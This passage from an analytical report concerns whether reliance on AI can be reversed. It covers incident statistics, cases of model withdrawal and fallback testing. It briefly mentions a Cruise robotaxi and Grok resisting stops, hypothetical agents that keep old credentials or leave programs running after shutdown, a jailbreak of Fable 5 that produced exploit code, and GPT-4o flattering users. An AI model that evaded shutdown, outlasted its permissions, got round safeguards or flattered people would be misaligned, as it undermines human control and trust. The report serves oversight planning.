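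OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that the owner can clear for farming now or later. If the owner waits and the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information, preserving it is worth 320 in total. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth 60 and clearing it after the wait is worth 140. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, while one who promised to preserve the forest forever would get only 60 if it held no valuable information.

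The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose full reliance on a system pays 100 if it is safe and loses 400 if it is not, and there is a 15% chance that it is dangerous. Relying on it fully now is worth

0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25

Another possibility is to begin with a reversible stage that pays 15. If the stage reveals that the system is safe, full reliance follows and pays a further 80. If it reveals a danger, the operator withdraws and gets nothing more. This plan is worth

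15 + 0.85 × 80 = 83

If the system is safe, the cautious plan earns 95, 5 less than immediate reliance would. If the system is dangerous, the plan earns 15 and avoids a loss of 400.

But suppose the stage reveals nothing and the operator moves to full reliance anyway. The plan is then worth

15 + 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 400 = 23

This is slightly worse than relying on the system from the start. The difference between 83 and 23 is the value of learning about the danger in time to act on it.

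Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) proves that option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information and do what they would have done before. The result holds even if people don't dislike risk, since the proof uses only plain averages. But Fisher emphasizes that the option has value only if people learn something by waiting.

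They also have to be able to act on it. Let d be the chance that the stage reveals a danger that exists, and w the chance that the operator then can and does withdraw. If there are no false alarms and withdrawal is free, the plan is worth

23 + 60 × d × w

With d at 80% and w at 50%, the plan is worth 47. If the operator dismisses its staff during the trial, w falls to zero and the plan is worth 23, however good the tests are. If the trial uses a weaker model that gives no sign of a danger found only in a stronger one, d is zero and the plan is again worth 23. But the reversible stage beats immediate reliance once d × w is a little over 3%, so even an unreliable warning can be worth having.

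Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter uses the example of climate change, where a government that delays action avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too. If a country delayed AI-supported breast screening for a year to study its risks, and a million women had scans that year, the Swedish results suggest that doctors would find about 1,400 fewer cancers in that round. Some of the women whose cancers were missed might suffer harm that no later decision could reverse.

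There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing at once was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for reliance on AI, and the 15% chance of danger used here is only an illustration.

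### The reversibility threshold

If people keep putting off withdrawal, it may eventually become too expensive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Rebuilding may still be physically possible, but it would take so much money over so many years, in competition with AI that already does the work well, that no institution would find it sensible to try.

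To estimate when this might happen, the paper uses a model in which human capacity shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. With its central values, an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgment loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year, so about 16% is left after ten years. The paper puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these values, 40 to 50 years with slower losses and 8 to 12 years with faster ones.

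The paper treats the appearance of a threshold in all three cases as evidence that it is real, but the threshold follows from the model's equation. In that equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, because nothing in it represents training or hiring. Anything that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually fall below any threshold above zero. The model assumes that people do not regain lost capacity, so its results cannot show that recovery is impossible.

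The historical evidence is also indirect. According to the paper, US federal spending on prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. This may show that governments neglect prevention, but AI did not cause most of the decline, and spending little is different from being unable to rebuild.

The idea of a threshold is more useful without the dates. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, legal, financial or political, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. The threshold for a particular service is then the point beyond which the people in charge would not accept the cost of withdrawal, even if they knew about the danger. It can move because that cost rises or because they become less willing to accept it.

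### Why nobody may notice the point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which withdrawal is no longer a realistic choice, and a service can pass it without anyone noticing. Suppose the payments operator closes its review office. Rebuilding it would take one month at first, but that time grows by 50% a year as former staff forget the work and manuals go out of date. If the economy could tolerate six months of slow payments, the operator would pass the point of no return after about four and a half years. No payments would fail that day, so the operator would find out only if it tried to rebuild the office.

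Averages can also hide the moment. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that a person's unaided performance holds up for a while as they delegate more, then drops sharply. Because the drop comes at a different time for each person, the group's average may decline smoothly. Suppose ten specialists can run payments by hand, one loses the ability each year, and the job takes at least four people. The average falls by a tenth of its starting level every year, including the seventh, when only three specialists still have the ability and the team can no longer do the job.

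That pattern is a prediction, and the paper says researchers should test it by following individuals over time. Park and colleagues hope similar monitoring could warn of a coming collapse in skill. Such monitoring would be more useful if it measured whether a whole team could still run the service, since a team can fail while most of its members remain competent.

A long period without accidents can also bring the point of no return closer. Barrett and colleagues describe organizations that relax their safeguards because nothing has gone wrong, and managers whose understanding of a system hasn't kept up with changes to it. Each change may be harmless until an event exposes several at once. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of every significant change, which can find weaknesses before they cause an accident.

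The point of no return can move. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) compares social limits on AI with environmental ones. Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs, which worked on the research, says the social limits depend on safeguards, how society responds and what alternatives exist. These limits can move further away as institutions improve, or closer as institutions weaken. In the payments example, rehiring two of the people who used to train reviewers might cut the rebuilding time from a year to three months.

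This also means that a service may recover after passing a supposed point of no return. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a loop of delegation and lost practice much like the one Park and colleagues modeled. The paper calls the loop self-reinforcing under current conditions but not irreversible in principle, and cites a 2018 experiment as evidence that attention partly recovers when people spend less time on digital media. A society might recover in the same way if it had time.

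### When reversibility is not worth its price

Reversibility costs money every year, while the danger it protects against may never appear. In the option-value example, suppose the chance of danger is 1% instead of 15%. Immediate full reliance is then worth 95, while the reversible stage is worth 94.2 even if it is certain to reveal the danger. The stage is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 1.2%. If the operator also had to spend 30 to keep its fallback, that threshold would rise to 8.3%.

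Delay may also defeat a project's purpose. Croy's examples are the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS, where a less flexible approach could be just as reasonable. A company might make the same argument for using AI to design a vaccine during an epidemic, though it could still test each vaccine before giving it to anyone.

Some changes are good partly because they are hard to reverse. Eradicating smallpox would have been worth less if the disease could easily return. Cities that replaced open sewers with underground pipes did not keep the open ones as a fallback. If AI made a service much safer for decades, keeping the old arrangement ready could waste people's time. It could also discourage investment, since few firms will build around a system that might soon be dropped.

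The power to withdraw a system can be dangerous. An official who can stop the payments network to contain a faulty model might also stop it to punish political opponents. Requiring several people to agree would make that abuse harder, but it would slow the response to a real emergency. Han and Boyle's proposal would help somewhat. It would let an official stop the network in an emergency, but that official would face a later review and would not control when the network restarted.

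A society does not have to make every use of AI equally reversible. Shu and Wei propose keeping three kinds of authority away from AI systems: making decisions that are very hard to reverse, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, and expanding their own powers without outside approval. They present a theorem that human institutions would then stay in control, but the proof adds little to the assumption that people keep the most important powers.

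Their argument about large numbers of decisions is stronger. If an AI system takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. A low average error rate is therefore a poor reason to treat irreversible actions as routine. On the payments network, the model could approve ordinary transfers, because the bank can compensate a customer for a mistake, but a person would have to approve the forced sale of a large company's assets. Shu and Wei also class shutting down critical infrastructure as irreversible, so once the economy depends on the payments model, switching it off could count as irreversible too.

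## What happened when AI systems were stopped

Most AI systems that cause reported harm keep running. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined 1,213 incidents and found that the system had not been stopped in 972 of them, about 80%. The other 241 incidents, and a few recent cases in which people lost a popular AI model, give some idea of how withdrawal works.

### Who stops a harmful system

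The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms from 2003 to 2026. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 of them by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez fixed these questions before the classification began and set the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

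| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organization withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Only 13% of the stops were technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a "kill switch". Institutions made the rest. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two deadly crashes in which flight-control software played a part.

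What should count as a stop is not always clear. Under Perez's rules, a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count. The table therefore lists no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, although the mall docked its robots within days, but it does list one for Uber, which suspended its driverless tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. A looser rule would lower the 80% figure, but Perez calculates that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise it to about 86%.

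### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, the legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) needed for a stop was missing.

American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after its errors and racial bias became known. Turning it off would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. By contrast, the technology itself was inadequate when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky, and nobody had yet built hazard detection that would have stopped the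 car in time.

| Type of case | Number | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| System without agency | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| System that assists a human decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Autonomous agent | 35 | 14% | 86% |

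The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 cases in different ways. The figures for autonomous agents are the most relevant to a society that is giving AI more autonomy, but they cover only 35 cases. Technology was missing in 30 of those, and only six of the 30 involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

Autonomous systems were also more likely to be among the 241 that were stopped, at a rate of 32% compared with 18% for systems without agency. This may be because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous, but Perez's data can't be used to tell which. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite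 its operators' first attempts to correct it. Perez used a May 2026 copy of the database, so it doesn't include the later attack on Hugging Face.

People probably stop harmful systems more often than the 80% figure implies, because if somebody stops a system before it does any damage, there may be nothing to report. Perez notes that the database is also weighted toward recent and highly visible incidents, such as deepfakes.

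The division between legal and technical gaps is less certain than the number of stops. Claude and Codex agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The coding rules treated harmful AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because victims lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. Someone could just as well call it a technical gap, since no reliable method exists for screening such content in advance. Reclassifying all 236 information harms that Perez classed as legal gaps as technical would lower the legal share of the 632 cases from 80% to 43%.

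### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement that someone stop, or be able to stop, a system or service. They are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, and California's AI Transparency Act.

Some of the seven have little to do with AI systems going wrong. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but everyone else can keep using the system. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension.

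The best-known rule is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring and lending. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The supplier has to build this in and describe the oversight measures in the system's instructions.

Article 14 does not define a safe state or give any public authority the power to press the stop button. Under other parts of the Act, an organization that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can order a supplier to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, though the supplier may have up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model. But Perez found no clear conditions for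 restarting a system.

Article 14 also does not require a fallback. A lender's credit-scoring system could have a stop button that works perfectly and satisfy the article, even if the lender had no other way to assess applications.

A single off switch may not be enough to stop an AI agent. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt one: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the supplier stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the operator shuts down the agent's server, somebody may be able to restart the agent elsewhere. Stopping the agent at any of the six places cannot recall a message or reverse a payment. None of the forty documents provides for a stop at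 several of these places at once.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say they may delay development or withhold a model from release, but Perez found nothing in their safety frameworks about halting one that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. In June, the US government had already used its power over exports to force a company to withdraw two models.

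### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.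 Like the delivery supervisor without a dispatch gate, it could not stop only the part it needed to.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable would have removed little of the danger.

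Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1, though customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The models had been unavailable for almost three weeks, about six times as long as they had been on the market.

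Nobody seems to have measured how much this harmed users. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could go back to whatever model had been adequate the week before. Some developers had never moved their main products to Fable. The harm was probably greatest for people with long, complicated tasks, where Fable had its largest lead over other models, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Customers also faced a new legal risk. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to consider whether they needed a way to check the nationality of people using their AI tools.

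The episode is good evidence that a developer can switch off a leading model everywhere within hours, at least when it runs on computers the developer or its partners control. It is weak evidence that a society could stop depending on AI, because hardly anyone could have dismissed staff, forgotten how to do the work or rebuilt a service around Fable in three days. The older models also did most of the same jobs, so the withdrawal tested a return to the previous model, not to work without AI. Because Anthropic was obeying a legal order that it publicly opposed, the case also gives little evidence about whether a company would withdraw a model voluntarily.

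### GPT-4o's two retirements

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been available since May 2024, from ChatGPT and offered the new GPT-5 in its place. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some had become attached to the model, which tended to flatter people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

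OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had a newer model ready and full authority over its product, but it was not willing to keep GPT-4o withdrawn over its customers' objections.

The company spent the next six months making GPT-4o easier to withdraw. It gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, improved their support for creative work and let users adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it went through with the removal.

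OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure may understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, most subscribers had clearly switched to other models.

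The retirement was only partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) explains that GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use its models, so businesses that had built products on it did not have to change anything that day. By March 11, OpenAI had also retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had improved to win over GPT-4o's users.

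These users were attached to one model's personality, which a hospital or bank would presumably care less about. But the first attempt to withdraw the model failed for a reason that could also affect institutions. A supplier may consider a new model better even though customers' habits and work depend on particular features of the old one. OpenAI then asked people what they would miss and changed the replacement, and the second attempt was easier.

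### When the service goes down

ChatGPT had an unplanned outage on June 10, 2025, which began as British workers were arriving at their offices. It lasted over ten hours, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*, and "ChatGPT down" became the second most common Google search in the United States that day.

OpenAI traced the failure to a routine daily update to its servers' operating system. The update restarted a network program, which conflicted with another one and cut the servers off from the network. API availability fell to 75%. Engineers had no emergency tool for quickly restoring the connections, which slowed recovery.

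Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* reports that during the ChatGPT outage, workers who used it regularly soon found alternatives, though these sometimes did less. Businesses that had built OpenAI's models into their products also had problems. Kustomer, which makes customer-service software, warned of errors in its AI agents and summaries during an incident that lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Kustomer incident* (2025). The incident was classed as minor, which suggests the rest of the product still worked. No study seems to have measured how much work people lost that day.

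Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue of how shorter outages affected the stock market. They examined eight ChatGPT outages, lasting about two hours on average, during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell to about 10% below average, and the decline was larger for companies that had published news that day. The decline took about 30 minutes to appear, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to understand information rather than to place trades.

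A later paper, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), found that individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. This is evidence that some of them used ChatGPT to trade, but not that they depended on it. An investor who waits two hours to buy a share may lose nothing. In the earlier study, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, about nine-tenths of ordinary trading continued during outages.

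Outages may be getting more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted six days of high disruption at major AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A day counts if users report more than ten times as many problems with a service as on its median day. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. It had almost no reports in early 2025, so some of the increase may have come from having more users to report problems.

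Frequent short outages give people practice at working without a particular service. The practice is less useful if they always switch to a competitor, because competitors can fail together. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world.

### Days and weeks without a chatbot

ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority intervened. *Beyond Code* (2025) examines how this affected Italian programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, and less experienced programmers did better. But ChatGPT was only four months old, the study covered a short period, and programmers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot.

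By 2026, frequent users had more trouble. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea to go four working days without language models and record each time they wanted one. They chose people who used language models often and scored as dependent on them. Six were students, and the others included a software developer, an English teacher and a content creator.

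The participants got through the four days, but often by doing less. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or dropped them. One stopped polishing the English in emails to a professor. The participants had underestimated how much longer their work would take, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Many had forgotten how tiring it was to find the right words for a web search, and they were reluctant to burden colleagues with questions.

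Participants also benefited. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt more strongly that it was their own. Some who did ask other people for help found that help more useful than a chatbot's.

Postponing work is a reasonable fallback for four days but not for four months. The study may also have missed the most dependent people. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. The researchers also excluded an eleventh participant, who did not follow the rules. But people who lost their language models for longer might adapt. One participant expected that after a year without them, people would discuss their work with one another more.

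### How the cases compare

| Case | Age of the dependence | Substitute | Who had authority | Did the stop hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About four months | Other AI tools, or none | A national regulator | For four weeks |
| ChatGPT outage, June 2025 | Up to two and a half years | Rival chatbots | Nobody chose it | Until engineers fixed it that day |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Over a year | GPT-5 | OpenAI | No, reversed within 24 hours |
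| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Almost two years | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Yes in ChatGPT, but not in the API |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three days | Older Claude models | The US government | For almost three weeks |
| South Korean study, 2026 | Varied | Web search and other people | The participants | For four days |

How long people had depended on a system does not by itself explain the results. OpenAI succeeded in retiring GPT-4o only on its second attempt, when the model was older. By then most users had moved to other models, and the replacement suited them better. This is encouraging because a supplier or government can improve a substitute even after people have relied on a system for a long time. The success also depended on having time to prepare. OpenAI took six months, which would be far too long if a model had begun to falsify payment records.

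The two stops ordered by governments lasted for weeks even though customers wanted the services back, while OpenAI reversed its own decision in a day. A company that needs its customers' goodwill may find it hard to withdraw a popular model, and a government order leaves it no choice. But the Fable order shows that an official can cut off everyone's access to a model based on evidence its developer disputes, with no clear legal process for challenging the decision or restoring access.

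In almost every case, people could switch to another AI system. Where they could not, the stop was short and did not affect an essential service. None of these cases involved an institution that had relied on AI for years, lost its specialists and then had to keep working without any AI. The payments network would face that situation if it withdrew its model in the fifth year.

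## Ways to test in advance whether reliance could be undone

The payments operator can learn before an emergency whether it could work without its model. It could check on paper, which takes little effort, or withdraw the model for a day, which is more convincing but might delay people's wages. It would have to check again whenever the model or the staff changed.

A hypothetical government office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 benefit claims a day. Its 50 staff could each decide 40 claims a day by hand. The minister requires the office to always be able to decide at least half the normal number.

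### Listing what depends on AI

Shelby proposes that a financial firm start by listing every AI component that each of its important services relies on, including AI inside software bought from other companies. Such lists are often incomplete, because suppliers and individual teams add AI that isn't recorded in the firm's register.

The firm then rates each component's criticality (how badly the service would suffer if the component failed) and substitutability (how easily the service could continue without it). A component is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if staff or a simpler program could keep a reduced service running within the firm's impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. The two ratings place each component in one of four tiers.

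| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without the AI, and rehearse it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure critical services do not start to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

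A component can change tier even if nobody modifies it. In one of Shelby's examples, a chatbot that answers customers' questions is in Tier 2 because the firm still has a call center that could take over. If the firm cuts the call center's staff too far, the chatbot moves toward Tier 1. In another, a firm replaces a fixed-rule program for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the firm has scrapped the old program and has no other way to do the work.

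Several minor uses of one supplier's model can also add up to a major dependence, so Shelby recommends rating each supplier as a whole.

The exercise reveals a failure if a critical service relies on an AI component that nobody had listed, or on a Tier 1 component that nobody had knowingly accepted. But the list can also be wrong about fallbacks. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm still counts on an old manual process that it has let deteriorate. The benefits office might put its AI system in Tier 2 because 50 people know how to decide claims, without asking how many claims they could decide.

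British and European law already requires financial firms to do much of this. The British operational resilience rules, in full force since 2025, require firms to map the resources behind each important service and show that they can stay within their impact tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their resilience, report serious technology incidents and manage the risks from outside suppliers.

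Both sets of rules cover AI that supports a regulated service. Shelby suspects that many firms do not apply them to it, because the people who check AI models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with those responsible for keeping services running. The rules also do not cover the benefits office because it is not a financial firm.

### Withdrawing the AI and letting staff run the service

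In a fallback exercise, managers cut off the AI system, and staff run the service with only what they would have in a real emergency. Observers record how long the staff take to reach a steady pace, how many cases they complete and how many they get wrong. Managers should set the pass mark beforehand, or they may be tempted to call any result acceptable.

The benefits office can predict the main result with a simple formula:

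share of normal service = staff × claims per person ÷ normal number of claims

If 50 staff each process 40 claims by hand, they complete 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, or 20%. The minimum is 50%, so the fallback fails. At that speed, the office would need 125 staff to pass. Staff cuts and slower manual work both make the result worse.

| Staff | Claims each can decide by hand per day | Share of normal service |
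|---|---|---|
| 125 | 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 20% |
| 30 | 40 | 12% |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 25 | 7.5% |

The share can also fall because the AI system works well. If the office can use it to take on 20,000 claims a day, the same 50 people can cover only 10% of them, though nobody has left or slowed down.

A count of staff can overstate how well an office could work without AI, because the remaining staff may also have become slower at working by hand. Suppose a claims office starts with 250 staff, just enough to decide every claim by hand. Each year it loses 20% of its staff, and those who remain can decide 10% fewer claims without the AI. The office could then decide 72% of its claims by hand after one year, 52% after two and 37% after three. At their original speed, the 128 staff left after three years could have decided 51%.

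The pass mark also depends on which claims matter most. If 1,500 of the day's claims are urgent, 50 staff could decide all of them at 40 each but not at 25, provided they could identify the urgent ones without the AI. The minister might reasonably set one minimum for urgent claims and a lower one for the rest.

An outage also leaves a backlog to clear. With 8,000 claims left over each day, a three-day outage leaves 24,000. If the AI system can handle 12,000 claims a day when it returns, and 10,000 new ones arrive each day, clearing the backlog takes another 12 days.

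A full exercise would harm claimants if the staff fell far behind. The office could start by having ten people decide 400 randomly chosen claims without AI, then compare their decisions with the AI system's before sending any out. This would take ten days' work, and it would measure the staff's speed and reveal disagreements to investigate. It would not show whether managers could reorganize the whole office in a morning.

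Managers could also make the AI system give wrong answers during an exercise instead of switching it off. Shelby recommends that firms regularly test a model on cases with known answers and switch to the fallback when its accuracy falls below a set level. The office could feed altered results into a copy of its system and time how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody notices, even a well-staffed fallback would start too late.

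Exercises may also make leaders more willing to stop an AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable. The paper is mainly about catastrophic incidents and preparations such as protecting food and medicine supplies, but a minister who has watched the benefits office work for a day without AI would be reassured in the same way.

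Gruetzemacher classes prolonged overdependence on AI as a form of accidental loss of control, and recommends "circuit breakers" for accidental cases. These automatic cutoffs are prepared in advance and quick to reset, like trading halts or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They suit AI agents that react to one another too fast for people to follow, because disconnecting them ends the problem. They work much less well for overdependence. Cutting off the benefits office's AI, for example, would leave 8,000 people a day without a decision, so a circuit breaker there needs a working fallback.

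An exercise at one institution can also miss a shortage that appears only when many institutions need help at once. Suppose ten benefits offices each plan to borrow 75 trained people from the same agency, which has only 75. Each office could pass its own exercise, but if they all use the same supplier's model and it fails, at least nine will be short of staff.

### Looking for ways a rollback could fail

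In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company might use a coding agent internally, and identified eight hazards. One is that the company sets up the agent in a way that creates dependencies that prevent a safe rollback (a return to an earlier version) or shutdown. They treat this as a hazard whether or not any harm has occurred.

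They derive three requirements from this hazard. The company must not create such dependencies. If they appear anyway, it must detect them and restore its ability to roll back before the AI does any more work that affects safety. If the dependencies have already caused harm, the company must isolate the system by other means, such as canceling its credentials, and redesign the setup before using it again.

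Suppose an update to the benefits office's AI system makes it save claims in a format that the previous version cannot open. Even if every decision remained correct and no claimant complained, the office would have to fix this before the system made any more decisions that could seriously harm someone. Managers would probably resist such a demanding rule for a service that seems to be working. A milder rule might let the system continue its existing work but forbid any expansion.

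Carlucci and colleagues looked for such problems using a method for finding commands that could fail to prevent harm, which Barrett and colleagues also used. With help from a language model, they produced about 250 scenarios and grouped them into roughly 30 types. In one type, an agent keeps its access after someone withdraws permission, because it still holds an old credential. In another, programs the agent started keep running after the agent stops. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also do damage by leaving files in a broken state.

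Other scenarios involve people. A manager may trust a system too much because it has performed well in the past, or assume that somebody else will act. According to some companies' documents, a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after an agent's session ends. The benefits office, working an eight-hour day, would decide another 625 claims in those 30 minutes.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that public documents identify an executive-level team that can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but do not name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use. The companies may have such a person without disclosing it. The omission is still concerning because Perez found that missing authority prevented far more stops than missing technology did.

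An institution fails this kind of analysis if a necessary stop or rollback could plausibly not work in time, for example because no one has been named to order it. The analysis cannot show how likely such a failure is, so Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards. They acknowledge that other analysts would produce a different list, and they did not observe how any company works in practice. The benefits office could learn more by restoring last month's version of the AI system on a copy of its current data and seeing what breaks.

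### Checking again before each upgrade

A rollback test carried out in March may be out of date by June. Han and Boyle propose that each important restriction on an AI system should have a "revocability record", which lists the assumptions behind it and the events that would require someone to check it again. The benefits office might write this one:

| Entry | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Send every proposed refusal to a member of staff |
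| Effect it should prevent | Somebody loses benefits without a person's decision |
| Service it must preserve | At least 5,000 decisions a day |
| Assumption | The AI can stop a payment only by refusing a claim |
| Evidence | A test last month in which no refusal got through |
| Events that require a new check | A new model, a new connection to other software, or a new right to delegate work |

If the AI normally approves 6,000 claims a day and refuses 4,000, under this restriction it still approves the 6,000 and leaves the other 4,000 to the staff. They can decide 2,000 of those, so the office makes 8,000 decisions, or 80% of the normal number. That would meet the office's minimum, which it would miss if it switched the AI off completely. But the restriction works only if the problem is confined to refusals.

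Suppose the supplier offers a new model that can also close inactive claims. Closing a claim stops the payment just as a refusal would, but no refusal reaches the staff. The new model therefore makes the recorded assumption false, even if it still passes every test of the old restriction.

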